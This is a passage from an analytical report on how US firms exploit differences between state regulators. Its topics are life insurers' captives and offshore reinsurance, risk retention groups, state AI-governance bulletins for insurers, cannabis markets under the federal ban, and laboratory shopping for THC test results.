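Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the NAIC in September 2026 whether the states could keep up with private investment firms' growing role in life insurance. Insurance Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) reports the NAIC's reply that new rules on bonds, credit ratings and private investments showed the states "adapting prudential standards as markets evolve". The NAIC saw no gap that called for federal guardrails. It also told Warren it knew of no material case of a private firm failing to disclose risky investments, which is hard to reconcile with the two companies' own corrections.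 Its better point is that since 2023 insurers have had to report an investment tied to an affiliate as affiliated, however they structure it. The states therefore already had the right rule but did not notice that a company was breaking it.

### Guidance on insurers' use of AI

The commissioners have also coordinated on AI without waiting for Congress. On December 4, 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin explaining how existing laws on corporate governance and unfair practices apply when an insurer uses AI. InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* points out that the bulletin is neither a model law nor a regulation. Quarles' *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin* (2025) advises insurers to keep a written AI program that covers governance, notice to consumers, internal controls, outside vendors and responses to regulators'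 questions.

The bulletin interprets existing state laws, so a commissioner can issue it without a legislative vote. That helped it spread quickly. By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it (NAIC, 2026), and Quarles found that the early adopters had changed little or nothing in the text. But 21 of the 25 adopted it in 2024, four in 2025 and none in the first four months of 2026. California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own rules or guidance, all of which except New York's came before the bulletin. Florida is not listed in either group. California, Florida and New York, the three large states outside the life insurance compact, have therefore not joined this effort either.

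Colorado has departed furthest from the NAIC's model bulletin. InsureReinsure's *NAIC Model Bulletin on the Use of AI Systems by Insurers* (2024) describes Colorado's regulation for life insurers as more prescriptive than the bulletin.

Regulators are now turning from written policies to checking what insurers do. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) reported in August that AI governance was becoming part of insurers' examinations, and the NAIC has widened a pilot program for evaluating their AI, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. At this stage, states that adopted the same bulletin may end up with different rules. Connecticut adopted it in February 2024. In December 2026 the state proposed that insurers continually test the AI they use in underwriting and claims and be able to halt its unauthorised actions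 (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*).

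## Insurance: firms that choose their regulator

An insurer's choice of home state matters a great deal when other states defer to that state's regulation, and two kinds of insurer have made particular use of the choice. Risk retention groups are insurers owned by their customers, and federal law lets one state regulate each group's business nationwide. They provide the best available measure of what overlapping state regulation costs. Captive reinsurers are affiliates that take over some of an insurer's obligations, often in a state or country with lighter capital rules. By 2012, American life insurers had moved $364 billion of obligations to the least regulated of these affiliates.

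### One state's charter for the whole country

In the 1970s and 1980s many businesses and professionals struggled to find liability insurance. In 1981 Congress let companies with similar risks form their own insurer to cover product liability, and in 1986 it let these insurers cover most commercial liability. They can insure a doctor against malpractice claims, for example, but not against a fire in the doctor's office (Webel, 2017).

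A group needs a charter from one state. It can then sell in any other state after sending that state its business plan and annual accounts. Those states can still tax its premiums and enforce their laws on fraud and unfair claims handling. They can examine its finances if the home state refuses to, and ask a court to stop it if those finances look dangerous. But they cannot require a licence or set the group's minimum capital.

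Congress expected members to monitor their own insurer carefully. To give them more reason to do so, it barred the groups from state guaranty funds, which pay policyholders' claims when an ordinary insurer fails.

The groups remain a small part of the market. GAO's *Risk Retention Groups* (2011) found that they collected $2.5 billion in premiums in 2010, about 3% of all commercial liability premiums, but their share of medical malpractice insurance was 13%. About 95% of the groups' premiums came from outside their home states.

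### What the extra regulators cost

In *The Cost of Duplicative Regulation* (2012), Tyler Leverty, a finance professor at the University of Iowa, used the groups to estimate the cost of being regulated by many states. According to Insurance Journal, he compared 147 groups with 85 ordinary insurers. All of them sold only commercial liability insurance and had started after 1989.

Leverty found no difference in compliance costs between the two kinds of firm when they operated in a single state, where both answer to one regulator. Among firms operating in several states, the ordinary insurers' expense ratio (expenses as a share of premiums) was on average 26% higher, after he controlled for other differences between the two kinds.

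The raw averages differ much more, presumably in part because the ordinary insurers were larger. An ordinary insurer spent about $9 million a year on compliance, and a group spent $2.9 million. Licensing fees were $187,000 for an ordinary insurer and $49,000 for a group. An ordinary insurer also spent another $74,500 each time it entered a new state. At that rate, expanding from one state to the other 49 and the District of Columbia would cost about $3.7 million.

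The University of Iowa's press release, *UI research* (2012), overstated the result by saying that consumers paid as much as 31% more for insurance. Leverty told Insurance Journal, in *The Cost of Duplicate Regulation* (2012), that the 26% applied to expenses, which make up perhaps 30% to 40% of premiums. The extra cost is therefore roughly 6 to 10 cents of each premium dollar, depending on whether that 30% to 40% describes firms with one regulator or with many.

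The single-state comparison is the best reason to trust the estimate. If the groups were cheaper to run, or if their home states had looser requirements, they should have had lower compliance costs among single-state firms too. But GAO found that more than half of groups sold in no more than two states, in both 2004 and 2010, and two-thirds sold in fewer than ten. A "multi-state" group may therefore be much more local than a multi-state insurer, and statistical controls may not fully account for that difference.

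The estimate also comes from property and casualty insurance, where states coordinate little. Life insurers, which can use the interstate compact, probably face less duplication. Leverty suspected that home and car insurers faced more, but he had not measured the difference.

Leverty took no money from the industry. He warned against reading his result as a case for federal regulation, because he had measured only the costs of the state system. He recommended that states reduce duplicated work and unnecessary differences between their rules. His 26% figure combines the effects of both, so it cannot be used to estimate how much insurers would save if states made their rules identical but kept their separate licences.

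### What the groups' members gave up

GAO counted 22 risk retention groups that failed between 1987 and 2003 and another eight that became insolvent by the end of 2010. GAO's *Risk Retention Groups* (2005) examined 21 groups that states had forced into liquidation. In 14 cases, some claims had gone unpaid or probably would go unpaid.

The most damaging failure came in 2003, when three risk retention groups based in Tennessee collapsed. Their members included about 50,000 hospitals, doctors and lawyers, and the state estimated that losses could exceed $200 million. Tennessee alleged that one management company had controlled all three groups and made them transfer 90% to 100% of their risk to an affiliated insurer, which failed at the same time. A Virginia regulator took 150 to 200 calls from members who had not known that no guaranty fund covered their policies. Many were shocked to learn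 that they belonged to a risk retention group, so they were doing little to oversee it as owners.

By a rough calculation, the Tennessee failures alone could have cancelled one to two years of the groups' savings. The groups collected about $1.8 billion in premiums in 2003. If every group had saved 6 to 10 cents on the dollar, they would have saved roughly $110 million to $180 million that year. The real savings were smaller, because so many groups sold in only one or two states. Members of all the groups shared the savings, while the losses fell on the members of three groups and on people with claims against them.

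Regulators and the industry disagree about whether the groups fail more often than other insurers. Missouri's insurance director, Lindley-Myers (2020), testified for the NAIC that the groups' failure rate over the previous ten years had been nearly twice that of ordinary licensed insurers. The NAIC was opposing a bill to let some groups sell property insurance, which would have put more business outside its members' control.

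Diemel (2021), in *Risk Retention Groups in 2021*, objected that she had cited no data and had left out the early 2000s, when the groups did better than other insurers. He counted 49 liquidations among the 521 groups formed since the late 1980s, or about 9%. For comparison, he took the 15-year liquidation rate for insurers rated by A.M. Best, 4.78%, and doubled it because fewer than half of failed insurers had ever been rated. The result was almost the same as the groups' rate, but the doubling is little more than a guess, and the two rates cover different lengths of time.

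A.M. Best's own counts of insurers that courts placed under official control, which Webel reports, are more useful:

| | 2000–2005 | 2006–2010 | 2011–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk retention groups | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Other insurers | 156 | 68 | 80 |

Diemel points out that the number of groups quadrupled between 2000 and 2008, which made more failures likely. This growth explains the first increase in failures better than the second, because the number of groups had stopped growing by the time failures doubled. But new insurers can take years to fail, so some of the groups that failed later may have been formed during the boom. The record suggests that the groups became riskier than other insurers after 2010, but not that they had always been riskier.

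Light regulation may not be the main cause of these failures. Most risk retention groups operate under state laws written for captives, which let them start with less capital. PropertyCasualty360's *Regulating RRGs as Captives Shows Better Solvency* (2007) reported that these groups had a better solvency record than those regulated as ordinary insurers. GAO found conflicts of interest in 10 of the 16 failures it examined, typically because the company that managed a group put its own profits first.

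### How states competed for the groups

More than 80% of the groups active in 2010 had their home in Vermont, South Carolina, Nevada, Hawaii, Arizona or the District of Columbia but did most of their business elsewhere. These places advertised to attract groups because they bring tax revenue and jobs. South Carolina promoted its low premium taxes, and Arizona mentioned its "unsurpassed" natural beauty.

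Some jurisdictions also changed their rules. In 2005, the District of Columbia lowered the minimum capital for certain groups from $500,000 to $400,000 to make it easier for them to form there. Hawaii had tightened its rules in 2001 for groups that insured sellers of extended car warranties, requiring yearly proof that the sellers could pay consumers' claims. New groups of this kind then went to the District and South Carolina instead.

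But the competition did not lead every state to weaken its rules. Vermont doubled its minimum capital to $1 million in 2003 to discourage weak applicants, and it refused to charter the warranty groups. Yet in 2010 it had 79 groups, more than twice as many as any other state. An experienced regulator with a good reputation can apparently attract firms without the weakest rules.

A group could also escape its regulator by moving. In 2004 two groups changed their home state while their original regulators had unresolved orders against them. One had been ordered to stop certain activities because regulators had doubts about who really controlled it. Neither told its old regulator it was leaving, and neither had any legal duty to comply with the orders after it moved. An ordinary insurer could not have escaped this way and kept its customers in the old state, because it would still have needed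 a licence there.

Other states had little confidence in the arrangement. Only eight of the 42 regulators who answered GAO's question about the federal law's safeguards thought them adequate. GAO recommended common standards, and the NAIC responded through its accreditation program, which inspects state insurance departments. Federal law still gives the home state most of the authority over a group, but other states can now influence how the home state uses it. The NAIC says multi-state groups are regulated much like commercial insurers, with the same quarterly and annual filings.

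State insurance commissioners had long disliked single-state regulation. But while Congress was considering federal insurance regulation, they proposed a version of single-state regulation for reinsurers, which insure other insurers, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC Re Oversight Proposal Mirrors Risk Retention Group Single State Scheme* (2009). Larry Mirel, a former commissioner for the District of Columbia, called the proposal a "paradigm shift".

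### How a captive raises an insurer's capital

A captive is an insurance company that mainly covers its owner's risks. An airline might set one up instead of buying a policy. States regulate captives lightly because the owner presumably understands its own risks and has no public customers to mislead. That reasoning is much weaker when the owner is a life insurer, because the captive then takes on risks from promises the insurer made to the public.

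Life insurers began using captives in this way after the NAIC required them, in 2000 and 2003, to hold much larger reserves against new term life policies and some kinds of permanent life insurance. *Shadow Insurance* (Koijen and Yogo, 2013) reports that in 2002 South Carolina began to let life insurers create captives that could use ordinary business accounting, which requires much smaller reserves. The state added a more flexible type of captive in 2004, and Vermont copied that type in 2007. By 2013, 26 states had some version of these laws. Vermont required only $250,000 of capital and let captives count a bank's letter of credit, which is a promise to pay, as an asset.

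Suppose that a life insurer has sold policies that will probably cost it $100 million in today's money. Its state requires reserves 10% above that, or $110 million. The insurer has $115 million in assets, so it reports $5 million in capital. It then transfers half of the policies, along with $50 million in assets, to a captive whose state requires reserves equal to the probable cost and no more. Leaving aside the captive's small minimum capital, the accounts look like this:

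| $ million | Insurer before | Insurer after | Captive | Both together, under the insurer's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 115 | 65 | 50 | 115 |
| Probable cost of policies | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Required reserves | 110 | 55 | 50 | 110 |
| Reported capital | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Capital as a share of probable cost | 5% | 20% | 0% | 5% |

The insurer's capital has doubled and its capital ratio has quadrupled. But the group has the same assets and owes the same customers, and the insurer must still pay if the captive cannot.

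The group's risk increases if the insurer uses its new capital to grow. Under the 10% rule, an extra $5 million can support another $50 million of policies. If the insurer sells them for exactly what they will probably cost, it again reports $5 million in capital, as it did at the start. The group now has $165 million in assets and policies that will probably cost $150 million. Its real cushion is still $15 million, but that now has to protect 50% more policies.

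Koijen and Yogo's model works on the same principle. An insurer's capital is A − (1 + ρ)L, where A is its assets, L is the probable cost of its policies and ρ is the extra share that its regulator requires. If ρ is lower for the captive than for the insurer, moving policies to the captive frees capital. *Supplement to "Shadow Insurance"* (Koijen and Yogo, 2016) shows that the insurer can even keep control of the assets, in which case the captive does not need a trust fund to hold them.

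### How large the practice became

Koijen and Yogo studied the reinsurance agreements that life insurers reported to the NAIC between 2002 and 2012. They called a reinsurer "shadow" if it belonged to the same group as the insurer, had no A.M. Best rating and was not subject to the reporting and capital rules of the insurer's home state. Liabilities passed to these companies grew from $11 billion to $364 billion over the period. The insurers that used them had about half of the market and passed on 25 cents of every dollar insured in 2012, up from 2 cents in 2002.

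MetLife's main company in New York had transferred $39.1 billion in liabilities to other companies, nearly three times its capital. An affiliate in Barbados had taken on $28.4 billion from within the group. Together, the MetLife companies had transferred only $5.7 billion to companies outside the group.

Koijen and Yogo built a statistical model of how buyers choose a life insurer and how insurers set prices, then used it to estimate what would happen without shadow insurance. The average insurer that had used shadow insurance would charge 10.4% more, and the industry would sell $6.8 billion less life insurance a year, a fall of 7%. These figures depend on the assumption that shadow insurance lowers an insurer's costs without affecting how many people want its policies.

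The effect on safety is harder to estimate because captives' accounts were secret. Koijen and Yogo assumed that captives had no capital by the standards that apply to ordinary insurers, and that the transferred policies and assets were as risky as those the insurers kept. Under those assumptions, the average insurer that used captives was 3.5 times as likely to default within ten years as it appeared to be, and the industry's expected loss was $14.4 billion, about a quarter of what the state guaranty funds could pay.

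Customers may not have both received the 10% saving and borne all the extra risk, because the price estimate assumes that credit ratings already reflected shadow insurance, while the risk estimate assumes that they did not. Koijen and Yogo concluded that they could not tell whether the practice merely offset excessive reserve requirements or made the industry more dangerous.

Evidence from New York and Iowa supports the more worrying view. In 2013 Benjamin Lawsky, the New York regulator who later introduced the BitLicense, found that many captives used by New York insurers relied on guarantees from their own parent companies. Those guarantees would be worth little if the whole group got into trouble. Iowa, which also chartered captives for life insurers, published the accounts of eight of them. Under the rules for ordinary insurers, six had significantly negative capital, and the eight together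 were $2.7 billion short in 2014.

Scott Harrington, a professor at the Wharton School, answered both New York's report and Koijen and Yogo's study in papers published by the life insurers' trade association. Harrington (2014) addressed Lawsky's assertion that shadow insurance hid financial weakness and endangered the wider financial system. *The Economics and Regulation of Captive Reinsurance in Life Insurance* (Harrington 2015) traced the growth of captives to the reserve rules and discussed the captives' efficiencies and risks. The industry's case has some merit. If the NAIC required reserves far above what policies would ever cost, the captives' negative capital would partly reflect an excessive standard. But that was an argument for changing the standard openly, and secrecy prevented outsiders from judging whether it was excessive.

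Regulators responded mainly by requiring disclosure and tightening rules. The NAIC began collecting data on captive reinsurance in 2013 and had adopted further requirements by January 2015. Vermont's captive business has continued to grow, and the state licensed 51 new captives in 2025. DRM's *Captive Insurance Update* puts the state's total at 707, including 82 risk retention groups and 37 of the special type that life insurers use. Most of the rest insure a single parent company.

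### Why the other states' acceptance mattered

Both arrangements worked only because other states accepted the home state's regulation. Congress required them to do so for risk retention groups, but they did so voluntarily for captives. The insurer's home state let it take the policies it had transferred to the captive off its balance sheet, and the other states relied on the home state's supervision of the insurer. Most of them could not have checked the captive themselves, because its accounts were confidential even from regulators in other states.

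A state that chartered a captive had little reason to be strict. It gained jobs and tax revenue, but if the captive failed, its obligations would return to the insurer. If the insurer also failed, guaranty funds in the states where it had sold policies would have to pay. By contrast, a Wyoming bank charter did not let crypto companies operate in New York, which required its own licence.

### Moving liabilities offshore

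American life insurers have also chosen regulators abroad. In 2002, 9% of the liabilities that life insurers had passed to affiliates were in Bermuda, Barbados and the Cayman Islands. By 2012 the share was 46%, or about $263 billion, more than twice the share in South Carolina and Vermont combined. These places offered lower taxes as well as lighter capital rules, so insurers did not move liabilities there only to escape American insurance regulation.

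The practice was causing concern again in 2026. In June, *Is private credit a $2 trillion-dollar insurance timebomb?* (Berry, 2026) reported that life insurers had moved long-term obligations to offshore reinsurers and captives, raising doubts about whether they had set aside enough to pay claims.

The Treasury has asked state regulators for their views on offshore reinsurance, but Capstone's *Insurers' Increasing Exposure to Private Credit Attracts Regulators' Scrutiny* notes that the department has no direct authority to supervise insurers. The NAIC's accreditation program can put pressure on Vermont or South Carolina but not on Bermuda. The insurer's home state therefore has the main control, because it decides whether the insurer may count offshore reinsurance when it reports its capital.

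## Cannabis: separate state markets under a federal ban

Federal law bans cannabis and state laws bar it from crossing state lines, so a company that sells in ten states needs ten separate supplies, each grown and processed in the state where it is sold. An insurer or money transmitter, by contrast, can serve the whole country once enough states have approved it. Licensed cannabis sellers took in about $25.9 billion in 2025, according to the UNLV Cannabis Policy Institute's *National Cannabis Report* (2026).

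### A ban that states need not enforce

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 put marijuana in Schedule I, the strictest of its five schedules of drugs. Outside approved research, nobody may grow, sell or possess a Schedule I drug. But California voters legalised medical marijuana in 1996. In 2002 federal agents destroyed plants that patients were growing in the state, and the patients sued, arguing that Congress had no power over marijuana grown and used inside California because it was not interstate commerce.

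In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress can ban cannabis even if it never leaves its grower's garden. *Federalism, Partial Prohibition, and Cross-Border Sales* (Hansen, Miller and Weber, 2017) quotes one of the Court's reasons, the difficulty of telling local marijuana from marijuana grown elsewhere. The Court also worried that local crops would leak into the illegal trade. Under this ruling, a state licence is no defence against federal cannabis charges. By contrast, the owners of a money transmitter can go to prison for operating without a state licence.

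But Congress cannot order a state legislature to ban a drug or the state police to arrest people for using it. In Reason's *Marijuana Federalism*, a review of an essay collection, the Duke law professor Ernest Young argues that this limit and scarce federal resources let states effectively nullify most of the ban. Congress does have direct authority over the District of Columbia. Voters there legalised possession and home growing, but Congress has so far prevented licensed recreational sales, according to Marijuana Policy Project's *key marijuana policy reform*.

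Federal courts sentenced 3,381 people for marijuana trafficking in fiscal year 2016 and 383 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rescheduling Medical Marijuana* (2026). That number fell by 89%, while the number sentenced for all drug trafficking fell by 16%. The figures do not separate licensed sellers from smugglers, so they cannot show how much of the fall came from federal tolerance of state markets.

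### Two promises not to prosecute

In August 2013, as Washington and Colorado were setting up the first recreational markets, Deputy Attorney General James Cole sent federal prosecutors a memo with eight priorities. They included keeping marijuana away from minors, criminal gangs and states where it was still illegal. States that regulated strictly enough to serve those priorities could expect the Justice Department to leave their markets alone. The memo did not change the law, and the department withdrew it in 2018.

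The second promise came from Congress. Since fiscal year 2015, a rider attached to the Justice Department's budget has barred the department from using its funds to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. Courts have read the rider to forbid prosecution of people who follow those laws (Congressional Research Service, *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana*, 2026). It does not protect recreational sellers. It also does not make medical sales legal, so if Congress let it lapse, prosecutors could charge people for sales they made while it was in force.

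Neighbouring states also failed to get the Supreme Court to intervene. In December 2014 Nebraska and Oklahoma asked the Court for permission to sue Colorado over marijuana coming across their borders. The Court refused, as the legal scholar Jessica Berch recounts.

### The law in late 2026

Twenty-four states and the District of Columbia allow recreational cannabis use, a number that has not changed since Ohio voted to legalize it in 2023, according to MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates*. The UNLV institute counted 40 states with medical programs in February 2026. The Marijuana Policy Project later counted 41, probably because one more legislature had passed a medical law.

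Opponents tried to reverse the trend in November 2026, the first election in which every statewide cannabis measure aimed to restrict the drug (Law360, *Massachusetts And Idaho To Vote On Restricting Cannabis*). Massachusetts voters rejected a repeal of recreational sales by about three to one (NORML, *Massachusetts Overwhelmingly Rejects Marijuana Legalization Repeal Measure*, 2026). Idaho voters rejected a ban on future ballot campaigns for legalisation.

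Federal law has loosened more for medical marijuana than for recreational marijuana. In April 2026 the Justice Department moved marijuana sold under a state medical licence to Schedule III, which also includes ketamine and testosterone. The schedule now depends on the licence, so the same marijuana can be in Schedule III at a medical shop and Schedule I at a recreational one.

To comply with the Controlled Substances Act, a medical business must also register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The order directed the agency to decide early applications within six months and let those applicants keep operating in the meantime. In November the agency refused to register businesses in several states, according to *DEA rejects cannabis business registrations in multiple states* (Angell, 2026). Eight days later the same newsletter's *Cannabis companies sue DEA over rescheduling requirements*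 reported a legal challenge. The opinion piece *DEA's Medical Cannabis Rules Are Working As Intended* (Jackson, 2026) argues that the agency's rules make sense for a pharmaceutical drug but not for cannabis.

A separate proceeding could move all marijuana to Schedule III, though recreational sales would remain a federal crime. The DEA held a hearing that began in the summer, and in October its administrative judge refused opponents' request to reopen it (NORML, *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing*, 2026). By November 6, the two sides had filed their final briefs and were waiting for the judge's recommendation (Angell, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*, 2026).

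### A new supply chain in every state

The UNLV institute traces the closed markets to the Cole memo. The memo prioritized keeping marijuana out of other states, which state lawmakers took to mean that each state's whole supply chain had to stay within its borders. Every state with a cannabis market wrote that requirement into law. The Justice Department has since withdrawn the memo, but the state laws remain.

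A brewer can supply several states from one plant, but a cannabis seller needs greenhouses or indoor farms, processing equipment and a testing laboratory in each state, whether it owns them or pays someone else. Green Thumb Industries, a Chicago company, reported 20 production facilities across 14 states at the end of 2024. This does not show how much money the company could have saved, because a national producer might want several facilities anyway. But if cannabis could be sold across state lines, the company could choose their locations by cost. The economist Robin Goldstein, writing in the UNLV report, notes that Oklahoma has some of the country's lowest labour and electricity costs. A company cannot use that advantage to supply New Jersey, because cannabis sold there must be grown there.

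Washington licenses cannabis growers, processors and retailers separately, so a shop can buy from independent growers as long as they are in Washington. An opinion piece from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is therefore too broad in claiming that a cannabis business must own every stage from seed to sale in each state to succeed. The piece argues that this requirement limits competition and raises prices.

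Companies need these duplicate facilities because cannabis can't legally cross state lines, and they would still need them if the states' rules were identical. Money transmitters similarly have to get licences state by state, but a licence application costs far less than an indoor farm.

Federal law imposes two other large costs, even on companies that operate in only one state. Section 280E of the tax code denies deductions and credits to businesses that traffic in Schedule I or II drugs. A shop may still subtract what it paid for its stock, but not what it spent on rent, advertising or sales staff.

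Suppose a shop buys cannabis for $5 million, sells it for $10 million, and spends $3.5 million on running the business. Its profit is $1.5 million. An ordinary shop with that profit would owe $315,000 at the 21% federal corporate rate. The cannabis shop pays tax on its $5 million margin before running costs, so it owes $1.05 million, or 70% of its profit. The UNLV institute gives 70% as the top of its range for the industry's effective federal tax rate.

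Many banks also avoid the industry, because money from a cannabis sale is the proceeds of a federal crime and laundering it carries up to 20 years in prison. Bills to protect banks that serve licensed sellers failed in 2019 and 2023.

The April 2026 order ended the tax penalty for medical sales, though a shop that sells both medical and recreational cannabis still cannot deduct the cost of its recreational business. The order did not legalize trade between states. Federal food and drug law separately forbids sending an unapproved drug across state lines, and the Food and Drug Administration has not approved marijuana itself. The tax cost can therefore fall sharply while the duplication across states remains.

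### Customers who crossed the border

Shoppers can carry cannabis home to another state much more easily than companies can ship it, though both are illegal. Hansen and colleagues measured how many shoppers did this when Oregon opened its market next to Washington's.

Washington's shops had opened in July 2014. Oregon's were supposed to follow in late 2016, but in July 2015 the governor signed a bill that let about 400 medical dispensaries sell to recreational customers from October 1. The early date gave the researchers a natural experiment. Because Washington tracks every retail sale, they could compare weekly sales in its counties along the Oregon border just before and after October 1. They subtracted the change in Washington's interior to remove the effect of statewide changes.

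Sales near the border immediately fell by 36%. Most of the drop came from purchases of more than six grams, as one would expect if visitors had been stocking up. Hansen and colleagues estimate that out-of-state shoppers had been buying 8.1% to 11.5% of the marijuana sold in Washington. By mid-2018, those shoppers had paid $44 million to $75 million of Washington's $923 million in cannabis excise taxes.

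Part of the 36% drop may have come from Washington residents who started shopping in Oregon, which did not tax recreational sales until January 2016, while Washington charged 37%. They would also have been crossing the border for a better deal, but it would mean that fewer Oregonians had been shopping in Washington than the drop suggests.

Hansen and colleagues also looked at recent Google reviews of cannabis shops and guessed where each reviewer lived from the other businesses that person had reviewed. They combined these guesses with the population on each side of the border to estimate how often people from across the border visited compared with locals.

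| Shops | Reviewers who probably lived in another state | Neighbours' visits as a share of locals' visits, per person |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, near Oregon, before Oregon's shops opened | Not used; estimated from sales | 18% |
| Washington, near Idaho | 38% | 73% |
| Oregon, near Idaho | 81% | 53% |
| Massachusetts, near other states | 55% | 44% |

Oregonians had less reason to travel because they already had medical dispensaries and a thriving illegal market. Idaho bans cannabis for every purpose, yet Idahoans near the Washington border visited Washington shops almost three-quarters as often as the locals did. The most popular cannabis shops in Oregon were in Huntington, a town of 440 people that is 84 miles from Boise, Idaho's capital. Idaho's ban is much better at preventing shops from opening than at keeping cannabis out of the state.

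The researchers suggest that this revenue could start a "race to legalize", in which states open markets to attract their neighbours' customers or keep their own. That is a version of the race to the bottom. But it has been slow lately, with no state joining the 24 in three years.

### Unsold harvests

Growers with more cannabis than they can sell in their own state have a stronger reason to break the law than shoppers do. In 2019 Oregon's cannabis regulator reported that licensed growers were producing about twice as much as the state's legal customers bought. Goldstein says too many businesses entered Oklahoma's market as well. A grower in either state who cannot find a local buyer may store the crop, destroy it or sell it illegally, often in a state where it fetches more.

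A surplus shows that growers had an incentive to divert cannabis, but it doesn't prove that they did. Arrest figures provide little evidence of diversion either. Between 2012 and 2013, the drug arrest rate rose by 9.2% in Idaho and 8.2% in Oregon, while the national rate fell by 4%. The rate barely changed in Nebraska and Oklahoma, the states that tried to sue Colorado. Legal retail sales cannot explain the increases in Idaho and Oregon, because neither Washington nor Colorado had opened a recreational shop by the end of 2013. Police may have been searching for drugs more actively.

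### Who may own a cannabis business

Many states also tried to keep ownership local. Companies from other states challenged these rules as discrimination under the dormant Commerce Clause. The cases raise the odd question of whether a clause that protects interstate trade applies to a trade Congress has banned altogether.

Maine required the officers and directors of medical dispensaries to live in the state. In *Northeast Patients Group v. United Cannabis Patients and Caregivers of Maine* (2022), the federal appeals court for most of New England struck down the rule, two to one. The majority reasoned that an interstate market in medical marijuana existed despite the federal ban, and that Congress's spending rider showed it knew about that market. The dissenting judge thought it made no sense to protect free competition in a trade that Congress had made criminal. In 2023, a federal trial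 judge in Washington state took a view similar to the dissent's and upheld that state's residency rule.

New York gave priority for licences to applicants with marijuana convictions, but only if the convictions were under New York law. Companies whose owners had been convicted in California sued. In *Variscite NY Four v. New York State Cannabis Control Board* (2025), the appeals court that covers New York also ruled two to one that the dormant Commerce Clause applied, and that the preference discriminated against outsiders. Congress could have given New York permission to discriminate, as it effectively did for state insurance regulators in 1945, but a federal ban on the product does not give that permission.

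Reason Foundation's *The case for interstate marijuana commerce right now* argues from the case law that states' barriers to interstate trade in marijuana are largely unconstitutional too. That goes well beyond these two decisions, which concern who may own or license a business inside a state. A court could extend the reasoning to shipments, since a ban on imports favours local growers at least as plainly as a residency rule favours local owners. But the court could strike down only the state's barrier, and transporting marijuana across state lines would still be a federal crime.

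Some states with many growers have prepared for interstate trade. Oregon in 2019, California in 2022 and Washington in 2023 passed laws that would let them make cannabis trade agreements with other states. The laws depend on a change in federal law or a sign that the Justice Department would tolerate the trade, and none of the three states has used them yet.

### Why the conflict has lasted

Enforcing the ban would be expensive and unpopular. Federal agents would have to do work that state police now decline to do, and close businesses that hold some 36,000 active licences. States that report their figures collected $2.9 billion in cannabis taxes in 2025. By 2024, 88% of Americans thought marijuana should be legal for medical or recreational use, and even those who support only medical use would object to closing the dispensaries.

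Attempts to create a national framework have failed for different reasons. Congress has considered bills that would protect banks, respect state laws, remove marijuana from the Controlled Substances Act or create federal rules for the whole industry. Apart from laws on hemp (low-THC cannabis that federal law treats separately), the UNLV institute counts only one reform that has become law, a 2022 act that made research easier. Legislators who want change disagree about how much, and the spending rider has removed the most urgent reason to agree. Congress can renew the rider each year without deciding whether marijuana should be legal.

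The cannabis industry has asked Congress for a different kind of help than pork producers and large insurers, who wanted federal law to free them from state rules. Cannabis companies mostly need Congress to withdraw the federal ban and leave state licences in place. The STATES Act of 2018, for example, would have recognised state legalisation. The cannabis patchwork has created much more pressure to limit federal law than to replace state laws with one national rule.

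Many of those who could push for interstate cannabis trade would lose from it. Growers in states with expensive land and electricity would have to compete with growers in Oregon and Oklahoma. Existing licence holders would lose some of the protection a closed market gives them. Marijuana Moment reported in 2026 that six companies run more than half of Pennsylvania's medical dispensaries. State governments could lose farm jobs and the related taxes.

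Separate state markets both hurt and help large companies that operate in many states. These companies could produce more cheaply from fewer sites, but they have already paid for the extra facilities, and a smaller rival without that money cannot easily follow them into each state. New York's licensing backlog is another barrier. In early 2026 the state had 4,522 applications under review and processed 46 of them in three months. At that pace, it would need almost 25 years to finish.

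## Cannabis testing and hemp: how firms found the weakest rule

Cannabis may not cross state lines, so a grower cannot escape a strict state's rules by shipping from a lenient one. But growers can choose which private laboratory tests their crop, and some laboratories report more favourable results than others. Other companies avoided the cannabis rules altogether by making intoxicating products that met the federal definition of hemp, so they could sell them nationwide.

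### Why a generous laboratory wins customers

States that license cannabis generally require an independent laboratory to test it before sale. The laboratory measures THC, the compound mainly responsible for the high, and checks for contaminants such as pesticides and mould. The grower chooses and pays the laboratory.

Cannabis flower, the dried buds that people smoke, tends to sell for more when its label lists more THC. *Evaluating Compliance, Potency, and Pesticides in Oregon's Marijuana and Hemp Markets* (Standiford, Crowley and colleagues, 2025), a report for the state's cannabis regulator, compared flower prices and labels and found that each extra percentage point of THC on the label was associated with about $270 more in retail sales per kilogram.

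Suppose a grower has 10 kilograms of flower that actually contains 18% THC. One laboratory reports 18% and another reports 21%. The higher figure adds about $8,100 to the flower's retail value and lifts it above the 20% minimum that many shops require. The grower will probably send the next harvest to the second laboratory, a practice the industry calls lab shopping. The first laboratory will lose business unless its results rise too. Contaminant tests create a similar incentive, because a grower whose batch fails may have to treat it or throw it away.

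Lab shopping is a kind of regulatory arbitrage that works even where every firm faces the same law, because growers can choose which lab tests their product.

### Evidence from Washington and Nevada

*The Cannabinoid Content of Legal Cannabis in Washington State Varies Systematically* (Jikomes and Zoorob, 2018) compared laboratories using the state's test records from June 2014 to May 2017. Their 2020 *Author Correction* removed duplicate entries, which left 215,285 results and barely changed the findings. Among the six largest laboratories, the median THC reported for high-THC flower ranged from 17.6% to 23.1%. A randomly chosen result from the highest-reporting laboratory had an 82% chance of exceeding a randomly chosen result from the lowest.

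Jikomes and Zoorob checked whether the highest-reporting laboratory had simply received stronger cannabis. They compared flower from the same grower with the same strain name, adjusted for the test date, and still found large differences between laboratories. This check is good but not perfect, since growers name their own strains and could send their best harvests to one laboratory.

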